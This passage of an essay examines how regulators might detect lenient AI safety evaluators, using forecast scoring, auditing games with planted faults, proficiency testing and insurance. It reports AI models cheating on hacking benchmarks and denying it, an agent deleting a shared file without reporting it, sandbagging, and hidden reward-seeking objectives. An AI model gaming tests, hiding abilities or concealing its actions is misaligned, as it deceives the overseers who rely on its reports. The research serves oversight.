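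A severe failure may require something that ordinary conversations lack, such as a determined criminal, days of unsupervised work or access to critical systems. It may also depend on an ability that appears only in the next model. And a model with harmful aims would have reason to behave well in ordinary use until misbehaving was worth the risk, so its good record would be misleading.

In its August risk report, Anthropic argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and argues separately that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. One of the arguments for the second claim rests on experience with earlier models. But the report lists as limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

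The little direct evidence available is discouraging. Anthropic's June comparison of Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 did not indicate how much more likely Mythos 5 would be to attack outsiders in AISI's scenarios. In the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, the model's own answers about whether an attack would harm real people poorly predicted whether it attacked. Similarly, S&P's nearly perfect record on company credit ratings in 2007 did not show how reliable its mortgage ratings were.

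A simple calculation shows how much depends on the link between mild and severe. Suppose half of all evaluators are lenient about catastrophes, and that 90 per cent of the others forecast mild failures well. The value of a good score then depends on how many of the lenient ones also forecast mild failures well:

| Lenient evaluators who forecast mild failures well | Chance of leniency after a good score | Chance of leniency after a bad score |
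|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 88% |
| 80% | 47% | 67% |

If the link is weak, as in the second row, a good score barely reduces the initial suspicion of 50 per cent, but a bad score still raises it noticeably. Regulators would therefore do better to use these scores to find bad evaluators than to certify good ones. Nobody knows which row is closer to the truth, because finding out would require scores for both mild and severe failures.

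The link between forecasting ordinary behaviour and judging danger would probably also weaken once an evaluator's licence depended on its scores. An evaluator scored on forecasting how often a model invents facts would get good at that task, perhaps by copying the previous model's rates. That method would have worked well enough for GPT-5.4, and it requires no judgement about danger.

Regulators could make the scores more relevant by choosing behaviours closer to the severe ones, such as using a password without permission or switching off a monitor. These are rarer, so the scores would be less precise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, that found only the four break-ins already discussed. Even if the search missed nothing, four cases are compatible with a true rate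 from about 1 in 440 million to 1 in 47 million. An evaluator's estimate could be four times too low and still fall within that range.

### Who holds the conversations?

A user may not notice when a chatbot lies, whereas creditors know when a company misses a bond payment. Only the developer can look across millions of conversations to see how often the chatbot lies, so a developer that hired a lenient evaluator would also control the data that might reveal the leniency.

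Privacy limits what even the developer can use. For its ChatGPT forecasts, OpenAI used conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models, after automatically removing identifying details, and published only totals. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, its coding agent and all traffic from other companies' software. These restrictions are sensible, but they probably remove many of the conversations that matter most for severe risks. Somebody planning a crime has good reason to opt out, and businesses are more likely than casual users to give a model access to important systems.

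Outsiders get much less access. METR's review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based solely on Anthropic's own document, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit Transluce, describes broader access, with Transluce staff spending six weeks inside OpenAI from early December. They can see models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from training and testing, but the agreed list does not mention users' conversations. Transluce can ask for more and will publish which requests OpenAI refuses.

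Public data can partly substitute for private data. WildChat is a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them, and their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They picked the better behaved of two models 64 per cent of the time. An outsider could do this today, though the conversations are old and contain little of the work that agents now do.

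The evaluator can get a proper score without seeing anyone's conversations. It could file its forecast and grading instructions with a regulator before release, and the developer could then run the grader on its own traffic and report the totals. The regulator's staff would still have to read a random sample, including conversations the grader had passed. They would also have to check that the developer hadn't left out the worst conversations.

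## Can evaluators be tested by repeat assessments and planted faults?

A regulator that can't read users' conversations can still ask a second evaluator to test the same model. If the two evaluators disagree, at least one is probably wrong, and the regulator can learn this without waiting for an accident. Working out which one is wrong is harder. A more direct check is to give an evaluator a model with a planted fault, so that whoever runs the check already knows the right answer.

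### When a second evaluator disagrees

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude models were easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but in one scenario Claude did as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. In a test of invented facts, Claude refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, which one evaluator might mark as caution and another as uselessness. OpenAI did not claim an exact comparison. For one test, its testers found prompts that worked on particular models and then reused them on others, which favours any model they hadn't attacked directly.

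The disagreement is much larger over Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that developers use to measure cyber ability. A model passes an exercise by finding a hidden string of text. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3 per cent of Cybench logs, and that a study called Meerkat had found it in 3.4 per cent of successful runs. Kouremetis, of the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 of the exercises and found cheating in 37.1 per cent of the passes. Models looked up published solutions or read the answer from the files that ran the test. On average, they passed 41.5 per cent of the exercises but solved 26.1 per cent honestly.

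These figures aren't directly comparable. Kouremetis gave the models web search and at first did not forbid them to look up answers, so some of the "cheating" broke no stated rule. The results under the strictest instructions, which threatened automatic failure, make a fairer comparison. Models still cheated or tried to in 8.5 per cent of those attempts, about 28 times NIST's rate, although the models and tools differed. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI found cheating on cyber tasks by all five models it tested, and that most of them did not admit it when asked.

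An evaluator who overlooked this cheating overstated the models' hacking ability, which is a strict error, and understated their tendency to cheat, which is a lenient one. A second evaluator's result can therefore show leniency only about a particular claim.

Evaluators can also reassess older models with newer methods. One of the 22 models was Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic had reported near-perfect Cybench scores without an audit for cheating. AISI also tested Opus 4.8 on scenarios written after the Mythos 5 incident and found a large gap between two models that Anthropic had called similar.

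Re-examination tends to make every old assessment look lenient, because better methods reveal faults that earlier ones missed and seldom make a known fault disappear. But an evaluator wasn't lenient just because it didn't use a method that nobody had invented. It is fairer to run the same new test on many evaluators' old models and compare how much the results change. If the measured rate of misbehaviour rises by half for one evaluator's models and fivefold for another's, that is stronger evidence that the second evaluator was lenient. It also helps if evaluators estimate the probability that later tests will find something serious, because that estimate can prove too high or too low, whereas a report of finding nothing can only prove too lenient.

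Much of the disagreement between evaluators comes from grading, since many of them use AI models to read the results. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three automatic graders, which flagged 14, 17 and 20 per cent of responses as unsafe. Those totals are fairly close, but the graders often flagged different responses. For two of the three pairs, a measure called Cohen's kappa was 0.47 and 0.48. Kappa is the agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce:

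κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders flagged responses at random, one flagging 14 out of 100 and the other 20, they would still agree on about 72 because both pass most responses. A kappa of 0.47 would mean they agreed on 85. They would flag 9 or 10 of the same responses and disagree on 15.

Some graders disagree because they apply different standards, and more careful measurement won't settle that kind of dispute. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a grader called Haiku marked most responses in one category unsafe on the ground that no AI model should give such advice in regulated fields. Other graders passed many of the same responses. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) similarly attribute differences between automatic and human evaluation to the different opinions that people and graders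 may hold about a task and its context.

### One test for every model

Most public data on the safety of AI models come from the developers' own evaluations, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) points out. When two developers publish different rates of misbehaviour, readers can't tell whether the difference comes from the models or the tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, removes differences between tests by running the same ones on different developers' models. Gray Swan writes the tests and keeps the items private so that they stay out of training data. At launch, the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models.

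One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, it has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one case an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. These are some of the results from Gray Swan and InternetUA:

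| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A common test can also expose differences in leniency between the developers' own tests. Suppose one developer reports that its model cheats in 1 per cent of runs and another reports 2 per cent, each using its own test. If the common test gives 2 and 20 per cent, the first developer reported half the common test's rate and the second reported a tenth, so the second developer's test was five times as lenient.

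But the common test may be too lenient. In the small experiment by peralice described earlier, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, eight times its rate at Gray Swan. Both figures could be right, because peralice's tasks were built to tempt the model, but the gap shows how much the choice of tasks can affect a result. If Gray Swan's scenarios offered too little temptation, every model would look better than it should, and the ranking might not change. Keeping the items private makes this harder for outsiders to check.

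### Error rates from agreement alone

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. In their example, several anaesthetists had judged whether the same patients were fit for an anaesthetic.

Suppose evaluators A, B and C each read the same 1,500 transcripts and flag the ones they think are dangerous. The last two columns show the method's first-round and final estimates of the chance that a transcript is dangerous.

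| Flagged by | Transcripts | First estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 244 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| A and B only | 171 | 94.3% | 94.7% |
| A and C only | 36 | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| B and C only | 36 | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| A only | 99 | 12.5% | 18.2% |
| B only | 99 | 12.5% | 18.2% |
| C only | 84 | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Nobody | 731 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The calculation goes as follows:

1. Treat the majority vote as the truth for now. At least two evaluators flagged 487 transcripts, so count those as dangerous and the other 1,013 as harmless.
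2. Score each evaluator against that provisional truth. A and B each caught 93 per cent of the dangerous transcripts and C caught 65 per cent. A and B wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the harmless ones and C wrongly flagged 8 per cent.
3. Use those rates to work out how likely each transcript is to be dangerous. For one that only A and B flagged, the odds start at 487 to 1,013. A's flag multiplies them by 0.926/0.098, or about 9.5, and B's flag does the same. C's failure to flag it multiplies them by 0.351/0.917, or about 0.38. The result is about 16.5 to 1, which is 94 per cent.
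4. Count each transcript as partly dangerous and partly harmless in those proportions, score the evaluators again, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

The estimates settle at 500 dangerous transcripts, of which A and B each catch 90 per cent and C catches 60 per cent. Each evaluator wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless transcripts. Anyone with the table could therefore discover that C is lenient without knowing whether any particular transcript is dangerous.

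This works only if the evaluators are right more often than wrong and make their mistakes independently. Suppose 300 of the transcripts that look harmless are dangerous in a way that none of the three evaluators can recognise, so each evaluator flags 10 per cent of them, the same rate as for harmless ones. Every number in the table stays the same, so the calculation gives the same answer. But there are now 800 dangerous transcripts, of which A and B each catch only 60 per cent and C only 41 per cent. The method still shows that C is more lenient than the others, but no calculation from the same table could show that all three are lenient.

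Evaluators could plausibly miss the same faults because they use similar AI models as graders. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) tested models on harmful requests in Bengali and had both Claude and Gemini grade all 15,822 responses. Claude counted 53.6 per cent of the attacks as successful and Gemini 50.0 per cent. Kappa was 0.787, and the two graders ranked the models almost identically. The paper reasonably concludes that its findings don't depend on one grader, but the graders would also agree if they both missed the same Bengali insult. Peer prediction, which rewards raters for answers that help predict other raters' answers, has trouble with the same kind of shared error.

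The method also assumes that an evaluator's error rates are the same for every model. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts rating mental-health advice disagreed to different degrees about different models. GPT-5 produced the most disagreement about boundaries, while Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most about how severe a harm would be. An evaluator's error rate on one model may therefore poorly predict its error rate on another.

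Dawid and Skene's method needs many cases, so it suits transcripts better than overall verdicts. If three evaluators judged thirty models, ten of them dangerous, an evaluator who catches 90 per cent of dangerous models would find about nine, and one who catches 60 per cent would find about six. Chance could easily produce that difference, so even someone who knew the right answers could not be confident which evaluator was better.

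### Models with hidden faults

Planted faults can reveal leniency that evaluators share, because the examiner knows the fault is there and doesn't have to rely on anyone's opinion. Researchers call this kind of test an auditing game. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published in March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the system that graded it, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. This suggests that access matters, but only one team had restricted access, so the difference could also come from skill or luck.

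Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set a harder problem. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which would lead an evaluator to pass a dangerous model. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and tried to make them hard to tell apart. A second team had 160 person-hours to classify the five models and got one right, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. Flipping a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

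Most of the second team's mistakes in the first round came from being too strict. If the examiners had included only faulty models, the team would have scored one out of two, and a team that flagged every model as faulty would have had a perfect score. A test of evaluators therefore needs clean models as well as faulty ones. Taylor and colleagues warn that detection rates can't be estimated from one team and so few models.

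To run more tests, researchers have replaced the human teams with AI agents. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They put each behaviour into four versions of one open model, making 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and finished each investigation with ten guesses about what was wrong. It succeeded if any guess was right.

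| Tools and models | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, all models | 35.5% |
| Chat plus the best extra tool, all models | 58.0% |
| Average across tools, easiest group of models | 51.3% |
| Average across tools, hardest group of models | 22.2% |

The best tool used a second AI model to write many varied prompts for the model under investigation. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve extra tools made the agent do worse than ordinary chat, and none improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools for looking inside a model helped in some cases but did worse overall than the best tools that only sent it text. So lacking the training data may have hindered the fourth team in the 2025 game more than lacking access to the weights.

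Success also depended on the planted behaviour. Using ordinary chat, the agent found a model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. An examiner could therefore make the same evaluator look strong or weak by choosing which faults to plant. The scoring was also generous, since an agent could make nine false accusations and still succeed.

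These tests need far less data than waiting for catastrophes. Suppose an evaluator claims to find 80 per cent of one kind of fault but really finds half. With error rates of 5 per cent, Wald's test would expose the overclaim after about a dozen planted faults on average, compared with 350 years in the earlier example. The faults would have to differ enough to count as separate observations, and in AuditBench the four models with the same behaviour clearly didn't.

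### A safety score checked without labels

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, used weakened models to check a scoring tool for settings with no established safety test, such as a Norwegian public agency choosing a chatbot. In the tool, an AI "auditor" plays the user and tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and an AI "judge" grades the conversation. The researchers ran the tool on ordinary models and on versions with their trained refusals removed. Nobody had labelled the conversations safe or unsafe, but a working tool should give the weakened versions lower scores.

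They measured this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen run on a safe model scores higher than a randomly chosen run on a weakened one, with ties counted as half. A useless tool scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Each model size had 10 safe and 10 weakened runs, which make 100 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.98 means about 98 pairs were in the right order. AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00 with the largest local auditor and judge, and at least 0.89 across all the reliable combinations.

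AUROC would not change if a lenient tool added 20 points to every model's score. The Gini ratio used for credit ratings has the same weakness, because it equals 2 × AUROC − 1.

Gautam and colleagues also asked how much of the variation in scores came from the model under test and how much from the auditor and judge. They reported this as partial η² (eta squared), which compares the variation that one factor explains with the variation that none of the factors explains:

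partial η² = variation due to the factor / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

The result was 0.52 for the model under test, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These add up to more than 1 because they are not shares of a total. For every 100 units of unexplained variation, the model accounts for about 108, the auditor for 39 and the judge for 33. The choice of auditor therefore accounted for more than a third as much variation in scores as the choice of model. The 95 per cent intervals, 0.21 to 0.39 for the auditor and 0.18 to 0.34 for the judge, overlap too much to say which of the two mattered more.

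When the researchers also let a frontier model act as auditor and judge, the figures became 0.46, 0.39 and 0.18. In the same units, the auditor then accounted for 64 and the model for 85. Stronger auditors lowered scores for both safe and weakened models, and the strongest nearly eliminated the score differences among the safe models.

An evaluator who wants to please a client can therefore choose a weak auditor and report the high score that results, without falsifying anything. The evaluator can also choose a lenient judge. Gautam and colleagues counted how often each judge gave a "low" or "pass" grade to failures that the frontier model considered severe. The smallest judge did so 44 per cent of the time and the better local ones about 10 per cent, while the frontier model contradicted itself in this way 4 per cent of the time. Any safety assessment should name the auditor and judge alongside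 every score, as Gautam and colleagues recommend, so that someone else can repeat the test with stronger ones.

The contrast between safe and weakened models was an easy one, because a model without refusals is obviously unsafe. Gautam and colleagues say that it tests only differences in refusal training. They also used just eight Norwegian scenarios for the validation. They found that Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, passed the same checks on at least one of its 38 scores, so the checks are not specific to their own tool. But passing shows only that a score responds to something about the model, not that it would reveal a subtle danger.

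### How laboratories test one another

Medical laboratories have used planted samples for decades, a practice called proficiency testing. American rules require clinical laboratories to analyse samples from an approved outside programme, typically five samples three times a year. For most tests, a laboratory must get at least 80 per cent of its answers right. It must handle the samples as it would a patient's and may not compare results with other laboratories before the reporting deadline.

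Many programmes report a z-score, which is the laboratory's result minus the accepted value, divided by the spread that the programme considers tolerable. A score between −2 and 2 is usually satisfactory, and one beyond 3 in either direction calls for action. If the organisers put 10 units of a substance into a sample, the tolerable spread is 0.5, and a laboratory reports 8.5, its z-score is −3. But some programmes use the participants' average as the accepted value. If every laboratory reported 8.5, they would all score zero and their shared error would go undetected, as it would if three evaluators overlooked the same danger. A programme for AI evaluators should therefore rely on planted faults wherever it can.

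Government institutes already run joint tests that could be adapted to grade evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes participants from eight countries and the European Commission testing agents together on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), three of the members ran the cybersecurity part. The institutes wanted to align their methods, not to grade one another. They could do both if they added a few models with planted faults and a few clean ones, and withheld the answers from the participants.

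Chemists mostly agree on how to measure a substance in blood, which gives laboratories an advantage over AI evaluators. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on the alignment tests. A proficiency test could show whether an evaluator finds planted examples of attempts to escape control, but the examples would reflect the organisers' guess about what real attempts look like.

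### Are planted faults like natural ones?

Software engineers sometimes plant errors in a program to estimate how many natural ones remain. If testers find 8 of 10 planted errors, they are presumably finding about 80 per cent of the natural ones too. If they have also found 12 natural errors, there are probably about 15 in total, with 3 still hidden. But if natural errors are only half as easy to find, the testers are catching 40 per cent of them. The total is then 30, and 18 are still hidden.

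Nobody knows the corresponding ratio for AI models. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect their planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training changes only a small part of a model, whereas a natural fault may be spread through all of it. Taylor and colleagues think the bias could go either way. They say planted faults may be harder to find than accidental ones, because accidental ones might show up in the model's reasoning, but also that their own planted faults may have been unusually easy to undo with further training. So a detection rate of 58 per cent on planted faults doesn't mean an evaluator would find 58 per cent of natural ones. It is much safer to conclude that an evaluator who can't find obvious planted faults shouldn't be certifying anything.

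Evaluators may also try harder when they know someone is testing them. In *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone of the US Centers for Disease Control described sending disguised samples to 13 laboratories that screened patients of methadone clinics. The laboratories often missed drugs that were present, and the results suggested that they took more care with samples they knew were tests. AI evaluators would easily spot a test that used an old open model with a made-up name. To disguise the test properly, a developer would have to plant a fault in a copy of its own new model, which would be expensive and possibly dangerous.

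Planting transcripts would be cheaper. Airport X-ray machines can add pictures of weapons to the images of real bags to test screeners during ordinary work. A regulator could slip twenty transcripts of serious misconduct into the thousands an evaluator reviews. This would test a real weakness, because Anthropic's records contained Mythos 5's malicious upload for weeks before anyone noticed it. It wouldn't test whether an evaluator can provoke misconduct that no transcript yet contains.

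### Finding a fault and reporting it

The inspectors at Brumadinho would probably have done well in a proficiency test, because they noticed that the dam fell short of the required stability factor. They then changed the calculation and signed off on the dam. Auditing games don't test whether evaluators will report a fault when doing so would disappoint a client, because the games have no client and a team wins by finding the planted fault.

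Outside evaluators publish unwelcome results, but nobody can count the ones they softened or left out. Publishing also seems to achieve little. Of the 211 adverse findings in the Belfer Center paper, policymakers took up 40 in some documented way, and only one case involved binding action. An evaluator who risks losing a client by reporting a fault may reasonably doubt that the report will change anything.

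To test willingness to report, an examiner would have to plant the fault in an ordinary paid assessment and score only the report that the evaluator files. The backchecks in Gujarat similarly tested auditors on the readings they submitted. For AI, a few people at the developer would have to know about the fault and keep it from the evaluator, even though the developer might prefer its evaluator to pass. If that is too demanding, a regulator could compare an evaluator's working files with its published report, as American inspectors of company auditors do. If the planted fault appears in the files but not in the report, the evaluator had the skill to find it but didn't report it.

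## Can forecasts and insurance put a score on what has not happened?

An evaluator could find every planted fault and still misjudge how likely a catastrophe is. Meteorologists have long scored probability forecasts with proper scoring rules, which are formulas that give forecasters their best average score when they report what they really believe.

The earlier score for predicted rates of misbehaviour is one of these rules, the logarithmic score, with its sign reversed. For a single event, the logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With catastrophes, however, the average may take centuries to emerge.

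### A small reward for leniency every year

Two evaluators forecast the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe within a year. These are their logarithmic scores, where higher is better:

| | Says 1 in 10,000 | Says 1 in 1,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | −0.0001 | −0.0010 | 0.0009 in favour of the lower forecast |
| Catastrophe | −9.2 | −6.9 | 2.3 in favour of the higher forecast |

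If the true risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 per model-year, an evaluator who says 1 in 10,000 understates it by a factor of ten. That evaluator will still score better than an accurate one as long as no catastrophe happens, and there is a 94 per cent chance that none happens in sixty model-years. One catastrophe would cancel the lead built up over about 2,560 model-years, or 85 years with thirty models.

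The Brier score, another proper scoring rule, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. After a catastrophe, the lenient evaluator's penalty would be 0.9998 and the other's 0.9980, a difference that would be too small to notice in any average that included ordinary questions.

A proper scoring rule also stops rewarding honest forecasts if the forecaster can't pay the penalty. If a regulator charges evaluators $1 million for every point they score below zero, a forecast of 1 in 1,000 costs $1,000 in a year without a catastrophe and $6.9 million in a year with one. A forecast of 1 in 10,000 costs $100 and $9.2 million. An evaluator who believes the risk is 1 in 1,000 does best on average by saying so. But if it has only $5 million, a catastrophe bankrupts it under either forecast, and the lower forecast saves it $900 in every other year.

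### Questions that resolve soon

Forecasters can instead answer questions about more common events, such as whether someone will publish a way to get past the model's refusals within three months of release, or whether a government institute will get the model to complete a hacking task that the developer says it can't do. An evaluator who gives a 5 per cent chance to events that happen 20 per cent of the time understates the risk by a factor of four. Wald's test would detect that after an average of about 20 independent questions, which evaluators could answer in a year.

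It is hard to find questions that resolve soon and also bear on catastrophe. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a field with slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". An evaluator may be good at predicting jailbreaks but have no idea how often a jailbreak would lead to mass deaths. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore want to supplement ordinary scores with a test of how well forecasters predict one another's judgements.

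### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

The economist Drazen Prelec proposed a method of this kind in 2004, for questions whose answers nobody can check, and called it the Bayesian truth serum. It works as follows:

1. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question, such as whether a model is dangerous.
2. Each respondent also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer.
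3. The scorer divides the actual share who chose an answer by the average predicted share (a geometric mean) and takes the logarithm. Everyone who chose that answer gets the result as an information score.
4. Respondents get a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions.

Suppose 30 of 100 reviewers judge a model dangerous and predict that 35 per cent will agree with them. The other 70 judge it safe and predict that 15 per cent will call it dangerous. The geometric mean of the predictions for "dangerous" is about 19.3 per cent. The actual share is 30 per cent, so that answer scores ln(0.30/0.193), or about 0.44. "Safe" was less common than predicted and scores about −0.11.

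Reviewers have a reason to answer honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A reviewer who finds the model dangerous expects "dangerous" to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than the average reviewer predicts. A reviewer who finds it safe expects the same of "safe". One of them will be wrong, but neither can expect to gain by lying. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that the organiser doesn't need to know respondents' prior beliefs, but that the method works only for questions with fixed answer categories.

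Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method by asking people which names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. Some participants earned extra for every item they claimed to know, 10 cents in the first experiment and 25 cents in the second. These are the shares of invented items that people claimed to recognise:

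| | No pay for claims | Paid for each claim |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, ordinary survey | 20% | 42% |
| First experiment, truth serum | 14% | 14% |
| Second experiment, ordinary survey | 24% | 55% |
| Second experiment, truth serum | 13% | 16% |

This is encouraging, because paying people for each item they claimed to recognise resembles paying an assessor for a favourable verdict, and the truth serum removed nearly all of the payment's effect. But Weaver and Prelec had set the rewards so that honesty would pay better. In the first experiment, claiming to recognise everything would have earned about $4 more, while the chance of a $25 prize for the best scores was worth about $8. A regulator would similarly have to offer assessors more for honesty than the developer pays for a favourable verdict.

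The truth serum did not correct sincere mistakes. Over half the participants with an incentive to be honest still said they recognised the invented language term "interjunction", and 43 per cent said they recognised a nonexistent third *Sister Act* film. They had probably confused these with real things. A falsehood can also score higher than the truth if enough people tell it. When the researchers scored participants in the first experiment who had been paid only to exaggerate, claims to know an invented item scored higher on average than denials.

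The same could happen with AI evaluators. If all of them call a dangerous model safe, and their average prediction was that 80 per cent would do so, each scores ln(1/0.8), or 0.22, despite being wrong. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the truth serum to train language models, describes a similar case. The answers had converged on one option but the predictions had not, so the formula gave the whole group high scores.

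The gap in score between honest and dishonest answers shrinks when everyone already knows how opinion is divided, and AI evaluators read one another's reports. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) points out that Prelec's theorem assumes a large group. Weaver and Prelec found the scores fairly stable with as few as ten respondents, but it would be hard to find even ten organisations able to test a frontier model.

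### Predicting the other team

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method for numerical forecasts. The organiser recruits forecasters with good track records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and asks both the same questions. Forecasters may discuss the questions within their own team. Each forecaster's prize depends on how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

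This does not obviously reward the truth. In one of their examples, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. In each case, none of them could gain by being the only one to change their answer. But if they know that one of them always does the serious work, the others can win only by answering 500 million too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* makes the same point, that people who expect others to aim for accuracy will settle on the most accurate answer.

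Karger and colleagues first tested this on questions whose answers could be checked. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices, a few weeks ahead. Some were promised prizes for forecasting close to the outcomes, some for forecasting close to a panel of expert forecasters, and the rest were promised prizes drawn at random. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for those judged by outcomes, −0.52 for those judged by the panel and −0.34 for those with no incentive to be accurate. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, those judged by the panel did slightly worse than those judged by outcomes.

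That is good evidence that people will try to be accurate in order to match experts. But the experts on the panel were competing to predict real outcomes. With AI catastrophes, neither team would have real outcomes to keep its predictions accurate.

The second test came closer to this situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under 13 different policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Their pooled forecasts of total deaths, with no change in policy, were too low:

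| Year | Median forecast | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 280,000 | just under 379,000 |
| 2021 | 110,212 | just under 317,000 by 29 September |

The 2020 result was within the range the forecasters had thought likely, and nobody could have predicted the pandemic's full course. But the forecast for 2021 was too low by a factor of almost three with three months of the year still to go. The prizes depended on agreement between the teams, so the actual number of deaths did not affect them. As with the Gini ratio for credit ratings, agreement on the ranking did not guarantee that the level was accurate.

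Two teams that both say 0.01 per cent will match perfectly even if the evidence supports 0.1 per cent. A member who sees the mistake loses money by reporting it, unless others are likely to see it too. Karger and colleagues considered this problem for private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 per cent chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 per cent, so the fact is worth using. With three evaluators on the other team, that chance rises to 73 per cent. In AI the decisive evidence is often private, as when METR relied partly on non-public material to judge Anthropic's February report. Reciprocal scoring would discourage an evaluator from using the evidence it obtained through special access.

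### Making someone pay for the mistake

Insurance gives the assessor a financial stake in being right. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, argues in AI Frontiers that developers should have to carry liability insurance, with insurers taking over the job of licensed verifiers. An insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses the client if it charges too much, so it has reason to be neither lenient nor needlessly strict. His best example is Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on billions of products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed reliable tests of electrical equipment because they paid for fire damage.

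*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), also published by the institute, argues that an insurer keeps monitoring its clients after signing and can refuse cover to any that ignore a safety standard. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not pay for the research.

The argument is much stronger for common losses than for rare ones. Suppose a policy pays up to $300 million a year, and the developer's ordinary lawsuits cost the insurer $30 million in an average year. A 0.01 per cent chance of a catastrophe adds $30,000 to the expected cost, and a 0.04 per cent chance adds $120,000. Nobody could tell from a premium of over $30 million which of these estimates the insurer believed. Weil concedes that extreme risks are unlikely to affect the premium.

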